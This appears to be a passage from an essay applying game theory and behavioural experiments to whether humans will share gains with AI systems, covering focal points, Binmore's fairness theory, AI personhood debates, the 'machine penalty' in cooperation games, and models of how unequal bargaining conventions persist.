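Schelling's samples were small and informal, but according to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, later researchers have widely replicated his results for games in which every way of coordinating gives all players the same payoff. These replications are good evidence that people can find focal points, but weaker evidence that they will accept one that puts them at a large disadvantage.

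### How clear the line is

The line between humans and AI has the advantage of being a single line. Ability comes in many kinds and degrees, so a rule based on it could put the threshold in many places, just as Schelling's map has many crossroads where people could meet.

A single line also gives people somewhere to stop when they make concessions. Schelling argued that focal points matter even when people can negotiate openly. Someone who has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold firm there, but if they retreat to 49, the other side will expect them to keep retreating. A negotiator needs to be able to ask, "If not here, where?" Some people oppose giving AI systems even a first legal right because they fear that more rights would follow, and their reasoning is much the same. "No rights for machines" is easier to recognise as a stopping point than any particular set of limited rights.

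The line is less clear in practice. If a person sends an AI agent to negotiate, anyone who refuses to deal with the agent also refuses to deal with the person. A human and an AI may each produce part of a report. A company run largely by software is still a legal party that can sign contracts. People can treat AI differently only when they can tell they are dealing with it, so the line works best for AI that companies sell openly as a product.

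The wording of a question can also change which answer seems obvious. Schelling observed that calling costs "dues" rather than "taxes" in a committee's instructions already narrows the ways it might divide them. Calling AI systems "tools" suggests that someone owns them, while calling them "colleagues" suggests that they should get something for their work.

### Equal shares, contribution and kept agreements

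Equal division is the most obvious alternative focal point. When Schelling asked pairs of people to divide $100 by each naming a claim, without talking, 36 of 40 people claimed $50. But people can divide something equally only if they agree on how many parties there are. If one human works with a thousand copies of the same AI, an equal share for the human could be 1/2 or 1/1,001.

People can also divide according to contribution or means. Schelling posed a problem in which two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to pay $25 in tax between them. Most respondents chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most went back to an equal split, apparently because income no longer stood out.

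Contribution could become less focal in the same way when people apply it to AI. In the share-or-take game, the AI does all the work, so a rule based on work alone would give it everything. Its developer could object that humans supplied the chips, the electricity and the writing that the AI learned from. As people have to weigh more of these claims, a simpler rule becomes more attractive, such as an equal split or a rule based on the line between humans and AI.

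A society could also include whoever can make and keep agreements. This boundary fits the logic of repeated games well, because it depends on how a party behaves and whether others can hold it accountable. It would include a reliable AI and exclude a dishonest human. Diamond traders in Antwerp already use a similar boundary. They hand each other stones without written contracts and shut out anyone they suspect of cheating.

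Reliability is a matter of degree, but an institution can draw a sharp line by issuing licences or keeping a register. It may not need much power to do so. In another of Schelling's puzzles, someone who had lost $16 and the person who found it had to make compatible claims to it or lose the money. A mediator with no authority suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and all 15 people who answered followed the suggestion. A public list of AI systems that may sign contracts could have a similar effect.

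### Fairness as a way of choosing an equilibrium

Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, argues that fairness evolved to choose among the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows. Our foraging ancestors had no leaders to make the choice, and any solution was better than none. He thinks fairness began with sharing food as insurance against hunger. Vampire bats, which die if they fail to feed for several nights in a row, similarly share blood with unrelated roostmates that have helped them before.

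On his theory, people judge fairness roughly as if they were bargaining without knowing which of the parties they would turn out to be, an idea that the philosopher John Rawls called the original position. The result is a rule of proportion, which Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, writes in a form that applies to a human and an AI as follows:

human's gain ÷ human's weight = AI's gain ÷ AI's weight

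Each gain is the improvement over some starting point. Culture determines the weights, which Binmore calls social indices and which reflect how much a society thinks each party is worth in that context. In the share-or-take game, suppose the starting point is no dealings and the two sides divide 6. If the weights are equal, each side gets 3. If the human's weight is five times the AI's, the human gets 5 and the AI gets 1. People who had grown up with those weights would call this split fair, even though it is the same as if the human had taken.

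Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, points out that the theory therefore allows very unequal outcomes. He argues that people could use it to undermine the egalitarian policies Binmore hopes it will support.

Binmore expects the weights to change over time until the fair outcome matches what the parties would get by bargaining with whatever power they have. He predicts that such bargaining would lead to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains. If bargaining starts from no dealings, the solution for the share-or-take game is 3 each, because 3 × 3 is more than 5 × 1. If it starts from the existing practice of taking, there is nothing to negotiate, because the human already gets the highest possible payoff. So even on this theory, the outcome depends heavily on which starting point people regard as natural.

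Binmore also suggests that fairness might extend to new parties when people mistakenly apply a family rule to strangers. The mistake lasts only if it happens to produce an equilibrium in the wider group. People who keep promises to a chatbot out of habit might be making a similar mistake, and the habit would be more likely to survive if the AI's responses rewarded it.

Sugden, commenting on Binmore's lecture, offered a simpler explanation. At a crossroads, the driver who arrives first goes first. Drivers follow this rule, which is easy to learn and apply, without imagining a hypothetical bargain, and they think it unfair when someone breaks it. Binmore replied that he also believes norms develop gradually through culture, but that fairness is special. If Sugden is right, the treatment of AI will depend less on a shared sense of fairness than on which familiar rule people happen to extend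 to it.

### Whether such an equilibrium would last

Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, objected that the folk theorem's equilibria lack dynamic stability in games with several players. An equilibrium is dynamically stable if a population that moves slightly away from it tends to return, and not every equilibrium is.

Suppose every human takes from AI systems and shuns anyone who shares with them. A person who takes but would never shun anybody does just as well, because nobody is sharing and so there is nobody to shun. Such people could become common by chance. Others could then share with AI with little risk of being shunned, and if sharing also benefited them more than taking, exclusion would collapse. A norm that protected AI could collapse in the same way. Taking from an AI that can't resist is less vulnerable to this, because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness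 to punish.

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, replied that Gintis's standard is too strict. No single fixed strategy in an indefinitely repeated game could meet it, because another strategy always exists that behaves identically until something unusual happens. Binmore and Larry Samuelson argue that populations drift for long periods among equilibria with the same payoffs. This answers the charge that the folk theorem is irrelevant, but it also means that support for a norm can weaken without anyone noticing, so the exclusion of AI could look secure until someone first tested it.

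Gintis also objected that watching and punishing others burdens the people who do it. Binmore answered that neighbours in a small community watch each other anyway, and that people who fail to enforce a norm face disapproval themselves. He wrote that an insider who treats an outsider as an insider "risks losing his own ...". If people break the rule now and then, others can see who won't punish them, and this pressure keeps non-punishers from becoming common. The pressure would be weaker in a large society where people deal with AI in private.

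Gintis thinks evolution gave people emotions that favour both reciprocity and their own group. These emotions could conflict when people deal with AI. Loyalty to other humans would support exclusion even without a threat of punishment, while reciprocity might lead people to reward an AI that had kept its side of a deal.

### Personhood as a status that communities confer

A society can also draw a boundary deliberately. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that communities confer personhood rather than discover it. By their definition, something is a person when it is appropriate for strangers to treat it as having certain rights and responsibilities, and to penalise those who violate them.

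Researchers at Google DeepMind give examples of legal status that did not depend on consciousness. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and hear a case against it when its owners are out of reach. In 2017, New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor. The researchers also imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. If it caused harm, a court could seize its funds.

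On one view, a society can divide the rights and duties of personhood into separate parts, so that an AI might be able to sign contracts and be liable for penalties without having a vote. But a separate set of rights for each kind of AI would be harder for strangers to remember than a single line between humans and machines. Courts and companies could look up the details, while people in everyday dealings might fall back on the simpler rule.

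Governments can change formal rules quickly. Informal rules usually change more slowly because people learn them by watching what others do and punish, although a change in the law can sometimes change them too. Leibo and colleagues cite research on American states that legalised gay marriage at different times, which found that legalisation itself changed attitudes.

Their account explains how AI could gain or be refused a status, but it gives little help to someone who thinks a refusal is wrong. If personhood depends entirely on what a community finds useful, a community that refused it to an AI capable of suffering might be acting unwisely, but it would not have overlooked a fact about who is a person.

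### Conflicting public signals

AI systems are legally property, as Salib and Goldstein stress in their case for AI rights. Recent public statements differ on whether they should be more than that. Business Standard (2026), in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, reported that the AI company Anthropic had banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from 12 November 2026. The ban covers only extreme cases, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

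Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" (*Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, 2026). He thinks models will become very hard to control if developers teach them in training that their welfare matters.

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, 2026). By contrast, Leibo and colleagues think that when an AI system has no identifiable owner, personhood could give courts someone to hold responsible.

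These positions conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's ban limits what users may do to its models, but the company still owns them, much as people may own animals but not torment them. The ban is compatible with the Pope's warning, which concerned rights and personhood. Suleyman disagrees with Anthropic more directly, because he opposes protecting the welfare of models at all. None of the three positions would give an AI a share of what it produces.

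### Evidence that a boundary has become focal

A focal point depends on what people expect of one another, so opinion polls alone would not show that people have settled on a boundary. Researchers could adapt Schelling's method by asking people how a human and an AI should divide the proceeds of a job, and paying them only if their answer matched a stranger's. Participants would also give their own opinion, with no reward for matching. If many privately favoured a share for the AI but wrote "everything to the human" when trying to match, the line between humans and AI would be focal. If most wrote "half each" when trying to match, the focal point would be equal division.

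The researchers could then add details, as Schelling did with the tax problem, such as that the AI did most of the work or that it had kept every previous agreement. If most people switched to the same new answer after hearing one of these details, then contribution or reliability would be a serious rival to the line between humans and AI as a focal point. If their answers scattered, that line would be fragile, but there would not yet be another focal point to replace it.

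Outside the laboratory, the best evidence would come from new situations. If a boundary had become focal, courts, companies and strangers would apply it to new kinds of AI without much argument. People would follow it even when it cost them money, as the Cs did in Schelling's letter game, and bystanders would side with those who punished violations.

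## How people treat machines in cooperation experiments

An excluding equilibrium requires people to treat human and AI partners differently when the choices and payoffs are the same. Researchers can test whether people do this by having them play a game for money, telling some that their partner is a human and others that it is a machine. In many such experiments, people cooperate less with the machine, a difference researchers call the machine penalty.

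In most of these experiments, the partners meet only once, so the folk theorem doesn't apply. A purely selfish player would take from every partner, so these one-shot games measure how far people hold back when nothing forces them to. Only repeated games show what people do when a machine can respond.

### One-shot games with a cooperative AI

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) report nine one-shot experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played one game for a fee of $0.50 and a bonus of up to $2. Those in the AI groups learned that their partner was "artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices". In most of the experiments they also learned that its developers wanted it to be as sensitive to outcomes as people are. The software cooperated as often as human players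 in the same role had.

The largest gap appeared in the Trust game. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either takes 100 points and leaves the first with nothing, or shares, which gives each of them 70. The second player faces much the same choice as the human in the share-or-take game after the AI has worked. A point was worth two cents, so sharing cost the second player 60 cents.

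Of the second players, 75 per cent shared when a human had passed, but only 34 per cent did when an AI had passed. Yet 83 per cent of second players had predicted that the AI would pass, similar to the 79 per cent who had predicted this of a human.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% |
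| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

In the Reciprocity game, which the researchers designed, the partner first takes a risk that can't bring it any extra gain. The participant then decides whether to repay the kindness or keep everything. About half as many people repaid an AI as repaid a human.

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. In both cases, a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too. A stag hunt player who defected against a cooperative machine would have earned more than the machine but less than by cooperating. Few did this, so the participants were not mainly trying to beat the machine. They cooperated with it less when they could profit at its expense.

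Karpus and colleagues found that their participants expected about as much cooperation from AI as from humans, which counts against distrust, an explanation they had considered. By contrast, people usually cooperate less with members of other human groups because they expect less cooperation from them. A good record might change people's minds if they excluded AI because they thought it unreliable, but these participants already expected the AI to cooperate and still exploited it.

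About a third of second players still gave up money to share with software. The machine penalty in these games comes from players who took from software but would have held back with a human, since selfish players would have taken from either.

An AI that learned from experience to maximise its points would soon stop passing. If 34 per cent of second players share, passing gets it about 24 points on average, while ending the game gets it 30. Passing is the better choice only if more than 43 per cent share. A human who passed could expect about 53 points. Once the AI stopped passing, its partners would get 30 points instead of 70 or 100. Karpus and colleagues similarly warn that machines that learn from people to expect less cooperation may cooperate less themselves. In the share-or-take game, however, the AI still gains by working when the human takes, so people can continue to exploit it.

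### Japan and the wider evidence

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions and offered comparable pay, with a fee of ¥50 and a bonus of up to ¥200. Nobody received the AI's points, and the researchers did not suggest that anyone would.

In the trust game, 56 per cent of Japanese second players shared with an AI and 66 per cent shared with a human. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were almost identical, at 42 per cent with an AI and 41 per cent with a human. The researchers conclude that the exploitation of AI seen in Western countries is absent in Japan.

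The evidence that Japanese participants penalise AI less than Americans do is stronger than the evidence that they don't penalise it at all. Japanese second players shared with AI significantly more often than American second players did. But if there is a real gap in Japan between sharing with humans and sharing with AI, and it is as large as the one observed, an experiment this small had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. The American data came from 2019 and the Japanese data from the summer of 2021, during the pandemic. The earlier team suspected that the pandemic had made some of its own later participants more cooperative, so timing may account for part of the difference between the countries.

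An AI trying to maximise its points would do best to cooperate with the Japanese participants but not with the American ones. With 56 per cent of the Japanese second players sharing, passing earns the AI about 39 points on average, compared with 30 for ending the game.

A broader review, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), fits the pattern in the American games. It pooled 146 studies from 2003 to 2024 in which the machine and the human partner performed equally well. People were about 0.65 standard deviations less generous and helpful to machines than to humans, and showed about 0.38 standard deviations less moral concern, including guilt. Their willingness to rely on a partner differed by only 0.02 standard deviations and their choices in strategic economic games by 0.09, and neither difference was statistically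 distinguishable from zero.

So people seem willing to cooperate with machines for mutual benefit but reluctant to make sacrifices for them. But the estimate for generosity rests on only nine studies. The category of strategic games is also broad, and an average across games where players can gain by exploiting their partner and games where they can't could hide lower cooperation with machines than with humans in the first kind.

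### Who gets the machine's money

A person who takes money from a machine may reasonably think that nobody loses. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) examined the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings.

They then tested how much this matters with 1,198 people in the United States. Some participants played a dictator game, in which they chose between two divisions of money and the partner had no move. Others made the same kind of choice after the partner had made a move that helped or hurt them. Each person made 30 choices, and the researchers paid out one at random. Participants earned an average of £2.23 for about nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a human partner or to a machine whose earnings were described in one of five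 ways.

| Partner, and who received its money | Rate of sharing |
|---|---|
| Human, who kept it | 29.9% |
| Machine, another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine, its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine, no information given | 14.5% |
| Machine, which "earned" it without any payout | 13.4% |
| Machine, nobody | 9.4% |

People cooperate about 21 percentage points less often with a machine whose money goes to nobody than with a human partner. When the machine's money goes to another participant, the gap shrinks to 6 points. People therefore still cooperate somewhat less when dealing through a machine, even though a person bears the whole loss.

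The researchers also estimated that people who were ahead would pay about £0.53 to give a human partner an extra £1, about £0.31 to give it to a person behind a machine, and almost nothing to give it to a machine with no person behind it. People also stopped returning kind moves when no human stood to benefit.

When nobody receives the machine's money, sharing with the machine destroys whatever is shared. Even a very generous person might then keep everything, so low sharing in these groups is weak evidence about how people would treat an AI that had something to lose.

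People also seem to choose convenient beliefs. Among those who played with a machine and were told nothing about its earnings, 42 per cent said afterwards that the money went to nobody. Of 150 other people who saw the same instructions but did not play, only 18 per cent believed this. Players had a reason to believe it, because it made taking look harmless. If people profit from AI labour, they may be similarly quick to conclude that AI systems have no interests.

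People sometimes exploit an AI even when they know that someone else will receive its earnings. In two of their nine experiments, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and second players in the Trust game still exploited it. People may care less about an unnamed institution than about another participant. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when an AI made decisions on someone else's behalf, which left everyone worse off, including the people the AI acted for.

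The machines in these experiments have no evident use for money. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023) reports that participants did not think bots wanted money, but thought their programming made them behave as if they did. This is close to the minimal sense in which game theorists say a player has preferences. This belief evidently isn't enough to make people share, since the sharing rate was only 13.4 per cent even when participants read that the machine kept its earnings.

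### Guilt

Another possible explanation is that people feel less guilt about exploiting machines. After the American and Japanese games, participants rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner reported average guilt of 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants reported an average of 2.5 after exploiting an AI and about the same after exploiting a human.

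The American figures may understate the difference. Only a quarter of second players in the Trust game took from a human, compared with two thirds who took from an AI, and those who took from a human were presumably among the least troubled by doing so. But participants gave these ratings after choosing and seeing the outcome, so some may have played down their guilt to justify their choices. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues therefore treat the link between guilt and exploitation as a correlation that still needs a causal test.

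The earlier paper suggests why people might feel no obligation to a machine. When a human cooperates, people may imagine that the person considered being selfish and decided against it, whereas they may think a machine merely did what its programmers made it do. If so, people could cooperate more with an AI that they saw as able to refuse.

An experiment with language models gives this idea some indirect support. For *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Partners exchanged free-form messages before each round. Participants received 15 yuan plus 0.06 yuan per point, and earned 63.4 yuan on average, including bonuses. The article does not mention anyone receiving the machines' points.

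The researchers gave GPT-4 one of three personas. The cooperative agents aimed to help their partners and cooperated consistently. The selfish agents pursued only their own payoff. The fair agents gave slightly more weight to their own interest than to the joint interest, and occasionally broke a promise to cooperate.

Participants who knew whether their partner was a human or an "intelligent machine" cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with humans. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents and about one standard deviation less with the selfish ones. People therefore cooperated less with agents that always helped than with agents that sometimes let them down, which is a bad sign for systems that developers design as willing servants.

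Participants broke promises to the fair agents more often than they broke promises to humans. Overall cooperation rates were still similar, partly because the fair agents reached more agreements.

Wang and colleagues also paid a bonus to participants who correctly estimated how often others in their group cooperated. Participants who thought others were cooperating were much more likely to cooperate themselves, and this belief was more closely related to their behaviour than anything else in the questionnaire. This would be expected if the treatment of machines is partly a convention, but it could also be because people assume others act as they do.

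Participants played ten rounds but knew that they had a new partner each time, so no agent could reward or punish them later. The experiment was therefore not a repeated game in the folk theorem's sense. It shows that people can treat some machines with the restraint they show one another, even when those machines cannot enforce it.

### Repeated games and retaliation

Fear of retaliation can't directly explain the gap in one-shot games, because a human partner can't retaliate in them either. It may explain the gap indirectly if people bring habits from daily life, where someone they offend can at least give them an angry look. In a repeated game, a machine can retaliate by withdrawing its cooperation.

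People in the S++ study did not know which of their partners were programs. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed once people knew. Karpus and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which people played with an undisguised talking robot. Human-robot pairs cooperated more efficiently than human pairs, but the humans still cooperated less with the robot than with one another.

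*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) is the closest test of the folk theorem's setting. At two British universities, 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After every round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing, so δ was 0.8 and the average game lasted about five rounds. The researchers told participants whether their partner was another participant or an AI chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.2. They paid each person for one randomly chosen game at £0.08 per point, and average earnings were £14.89, including a £5 fee. The paper describes no payment to anyone for the AI's points.

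| (participant, partner) | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| Participant defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

If players threaten to retaliate permanently against defection, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.35. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Two players who always cooperate can expect 150 points each per game. A player who always defects against a partner that retaliates can expect 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of about four more, for a total of 105, which is worth £3.60 less.

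The AI nearly always cooperated in the first round, and its later play fitted tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's previous move, so exploiting it was unprofitable. Participants who couldn't talk to it often missed the chance to cooperate, and the estimates suggest that about 40 per cent of them followed a strategy of always defecting.

| Partner and chat | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated |
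|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | about 77% | 69% |

A single conversation raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points. Anwar and Georgalos think it let the two sides coordinate on the cooperative equilibrium. The payoffs were the same in every group, so the conversation seems to have changed which equilibrium people expected.

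When participants could chat, they cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human. The most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner but unconditional cooperation with the AI. Unconditional cooperation fitted 40 per cent of participants paired with the AI, compared with 15 per cent of those paired with a human. Since so few players ever defected, it is hard to tell unconditional cooperators from people who would have retaliated if their partner had defected.

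These comparisons have some weaknesses. The participants who chatted with the AI were all in Lancaster, while those who played a human or played the AI without chat were all in Birmingham. The differences found in both main comparisons could therefore partly reflect the laboratory, although the student populations were similar and the researchers don't expect the location to matter. Participants also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round but only 40 seconds to chat with a human.

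No group of humans played each other without chat, so the 49 per cent figure does not show whether people cooperated less because their partner was an AI. Anwar and Georgalos modelled their design on an earlier experiment in which a conversation before play raised cooperation between humans by 53 percentage points, so cooperation without it can't have been above 47 per cent. Players in that experiment sometimes saw each other's moves incorrectly, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but people who can't talk may cooperate about as little with one another as with an AI.

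*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that incentives can reduce the penalty for partners whom people assume to be machines. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma online against learning algorithms. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when the algorithm maximised its own profit than when it imitated humans. People may therefore reason more strategically about a machine with a clear goal.

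People can cooperate with a machine in this way without feeling that they owe it anything. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) distinguishes how a machine responds to a person's actions from whether the person interprets that response as a sign of social obligation, and notes that cooperation can coexist with unequal obligations. A person who cooperates with an AI only because it would retaliate has no reason to continue if it can no longer retaliate.

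Of the three explanations, the best supported by experiments is that people share less with a machine because no human benefits from its earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues randomly varied whether a human benefited, and the sharing rate changed greatly. The evidence on guilt is consistent but correlational. Retaliation probably matters in repeated games, although the largest effect there came from conversation, and the AI's tendency to retaliate was similar in every group.

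### From the laboratory to a society

The sums in all these experiments were small. An American second player gained 60 cents by taking from an AI, while a company that keeps what its AI systems produce may gain millions. Higher stakes could make people less willing to share with AI, but people would also lose more if a productive partner stopped cooperating.

The interactions were also short. Anwar and Georgalos reset the AI after each game, so it kept no record of how the participant had treated it. About five rounds of play can't show whether people would gradually test how much they could take, or whether their habits would change over years of working with the same system.

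The instructions also stated exactly what each partner was, which made the distinction between human and AI unusually conspicuous. In everyday dealings, people may not know whether a partner is an AI, or may see only what a whole group has done. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when group members saw only anonymous totals, the group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but whether a partner was labelled human or AI did not. Members who saw only totals could not easily single out the machine for worse treatment.

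The main experiments also studied people in pairs. Participants could not see how others treated a machine, and they could not shun anyone for sharing with a machine or exploiting one. These experiments can show whether individuals already tend to take from AI, but they don't test exclusion that depends on humans punishing one another.

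## Whether history locks an unequal arrangement in

People already own AI systems and keep what the systems produce. If several arrangements could be stable, this one may last simply because it came first. Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on early events, including accidental ones. The classic example is Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies, which Hila (2026) summarises in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*. Once most people have adopted an inferior product, a newcomer may be better off choosing it over a superior rival, because the popular product is cheaper to make and works with what everyone else has.

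Similarly, people keep following a convention because others do. But people also make mistakes, experiment and rebel, and if enough of them do so at once, the population can move to another convention. Game theorists have worked out which conventions best withstand such deviations.

### Mistakes and the long run

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, modelled people who play a coordination game many times with changing partners. Each person knows only part of what others did before and chooses the best reply to that. People occasionally make mistakes, but a convention usually survives them because one odd choice hardly changes what people expect. Eventually, enough mistakes will happen close together to change many people's expectations, and the population will switch to a different convention.

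Some conventions take more mistakes to upset than others, and a small difference in that number can greatly change how long a convention lasts. If each person errs independently once in 100 rounds, three particular people err together once in a million rounds, and five do so once in 10 billion. A convention that five mistakes can upset therefore lasts about 10,000 times as long as one that three can upset. If people err once in 1,000 rounds, it lasts about a million times as long as the other.

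As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in one convention, called the stochastically stable one. This is usually the convention that is hardest to leave, but when there are more than two, it also matters how easily the population reaches each one from the others. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, likewise found that continual mistakes "drastically reduce the set of equilibria".

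Unlike players in the folk theorem, the players in these models don't threaten or punish one another. They only adjust to what they expect others to do. The results therefore apply more directly to conventions about how to divide something than to exclusion that depends on humans punishing those who include AI.

### A bargain with three possible demands

This example applies the theory to humans and AI, using invented numbers. Many humans and many AI systems meet in random pairs to divide 10. Each side demands 4, 5 or 6, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 10. Three conventions are possible: humans get 6 and AIs get 4, both get 5, or humans get 4 and AIs get 6.

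If a fraction p of the AIs start demanding 5 under the convention that favours humans, a human who still demands 6 gets it only from the other AIs, for an average of 6(1 − p). A human who demands 5 gets 5 from every AI, so demanding 5 is better once p is more than 1/6, and the population tips to equal division.

Humans could also start the change. If a fraction q of them demand only 5, an AI that demands 5 gets 5q on average, while an AI that demands 4 always gets 4. AIs raise their demand only when q is more than 4/5.

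Equal division can revert to unequal division in the same way. If a fraction r of humans demand 6, an AI that demands 5 gets 5(1 − r), so it does better to demand 4 once r is more than 1/5.

| Change of convention | Who departs from the convention | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 6 for humans to equal division | AIs demand 5 | more than 1/6 |
| From 6 for humans to equal division | Humans settle for 5 | more than 4/5 |
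| From equal division to 6 for humans | Humans demand 6 | more than 1/5 |
| From equal division to 6 for humans | AIs settle for 4 | more than 5/6 |

With 100 humans and 100 AIs that err equally often, errors by 17 AIs can upset the convention that favours humans, but it takes errors by 21 humans to upset equal division. This is because humans lose a sixth of their share by giving way under the convention that favours them, while AIs lose a fifth of theirs by giving way under equal division, so AIs hold out a little longer. The same is true of the convention that favours AIs, with the sides reversed, so equal division is stochastically stable.

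A very unequal convention is harder to leave in one jump. If humans get 9 and AIs get 1, and the AIs' only alternative is to demand half, more than 4/9 of them must demand half for the convention to change. If they can instead demand one more each time, the population can reach equality in four steps, which require more than 1/9, 1/8, 1/7 and 1/6 of the AIs. Reversing those steps requires more than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of the humans, respectively, so moving towards equality is easier than moving away from it at every stage. A society that recognised partial claims could therefore leave an extreme arrangement more easily than one that offered AIs only full equality or nothing.

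### How long the long run can be

Suppose each of the 100 AIs has a 5 per cent chance of demanding 5 in any round. At least 17 will do so in the same round about once in 106,000 rounds. If humans are just as likely to demand 6 under equal division, at least 21 of the 100 will do so in the same round about once in 48 million rounds. By this rough measure, equal division lasts about 450 times as long as the unequal convention.

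But a society that starts with the unequal convention may wait a long time to leave it. At one round a day, a wait of 106,000 rounds lasts 290 years. With 200 AIs, leaving requires at least 34 of them to make the same mistake at once, which happens about once in 2.2 billion rounds, or 6 million years. Most societies would not last long enough for the theory's prediction to matter.

How long an unequal arrangement lasts depends on the number of bargaining rounds, so it can change sooner when AI systems bargain quickly. At one bargain a second, 106,000 rounds take about 29 hours and 2.2 billion take about 69 years. Humans could not bargain that fast in person, but they could through software agents. The wait can also be much shorter when people deal mainly with a small circle, because a few mistakes are enough to move a small group to a different arrangement.

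These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, which may not be true of AI. If all 100 systems run on the same underlying model, a single update can make them all ask for 5, or all settle for 4, at once. The length of the wait would then depend mostly on what the developer decides.

### AIs that never ask for more

Developers could also train AIs never to demand more than the convention gives them. The unequal convention could then no longer end in the easiest way, with a sixth of the AIs asking for 5. Humans would have to start the change. Either more than 4/5 of them would have to settle for 5, or more than 2/3 would have to demand only 4, in which case AIs would do better to demand 6. Equal division would still break down if more than 1/5 of humans demanded 6, so the unequal convention would become much more stable than equal division.

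That assumes the AIs still respond when humans become more generous. If training stops them from accepting more even when humans offer it, the population can't leave the unequal convention at all.

Even if the training makes AIs only slightly less likely to ask for 5, it can make the unequal division harder to upset than the equal one. In the example with 100 on each side, suppose it reduces the chance that an AI asks for 5 from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, while humans still overreach 5 per cent of the time. The 17 or more AIs needed to upset the unequal division then ask for 5 together about once in 125 million rounds, while the 21 or more humans needed to upset equal division overreach together about once in 48 million.

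Unlike the willing servants described earlier, these AIs may still prefer getting 5 to getting 4. But humans might take their lack of demands as a sign that the AIs are content with 4.

### How arbitrary labels become classes

The calculations so far compare conventions that already exist. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates how such conventions arise. Its simulated people demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a prize in a game with the same rules. Each remembers the demands of a fixed number of past opponents and usually makes the best reply to them, but sometimes makes a random demand.

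When everyone looks alike, equal division is the only stable norm, but the population can also get stuck in a "fractious" state, in which some people demand 70, others demand 30, and nobody learns to compromise. In one run with 100 people, this lasted for more than a billion periods. People received about a quarter of the prize on average, half of what equal division would have given them.

The researchers then gave each player one of two labels, such as dark or light. The labels were unrelated to ability, but players could remember how opponents with each label had behaved. In runs with 50 players of each type, both the starting state and the result were random. In one run, both types were close to dividing equally with everyone after 150 periods. In another, equal division prevailed within each type after 225 periods, but the dark players demanded 70 from the light players, who accepted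 30. In a third, the dark players shared equally among themselves and exploited the light players, who could not agree with one another.

Equal division within and between the types is stochastically stable in this model. But even with only 10 people, a memory of 13 encounters and an error rate of 10 per cent, a single-type population took more than 100,000 periods on average to get from the fractious state to equal division. With a memory of 18 encounters, it took about a million periods. Axtell and colleagues note that no human society could have a million interactions per person. They did not try to measure escapes from the class systems systematically because these were so rare.

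These simulations show that a lasting unequal division between humans and AI would not be evidence that either side had earned its share. They can't show which division would emerge, because real humans and AIs differ in ways that affect what they can demand, and their dealings start close to the unequal convention rather than from a random state.

### Why the side that adapts slowly can do better

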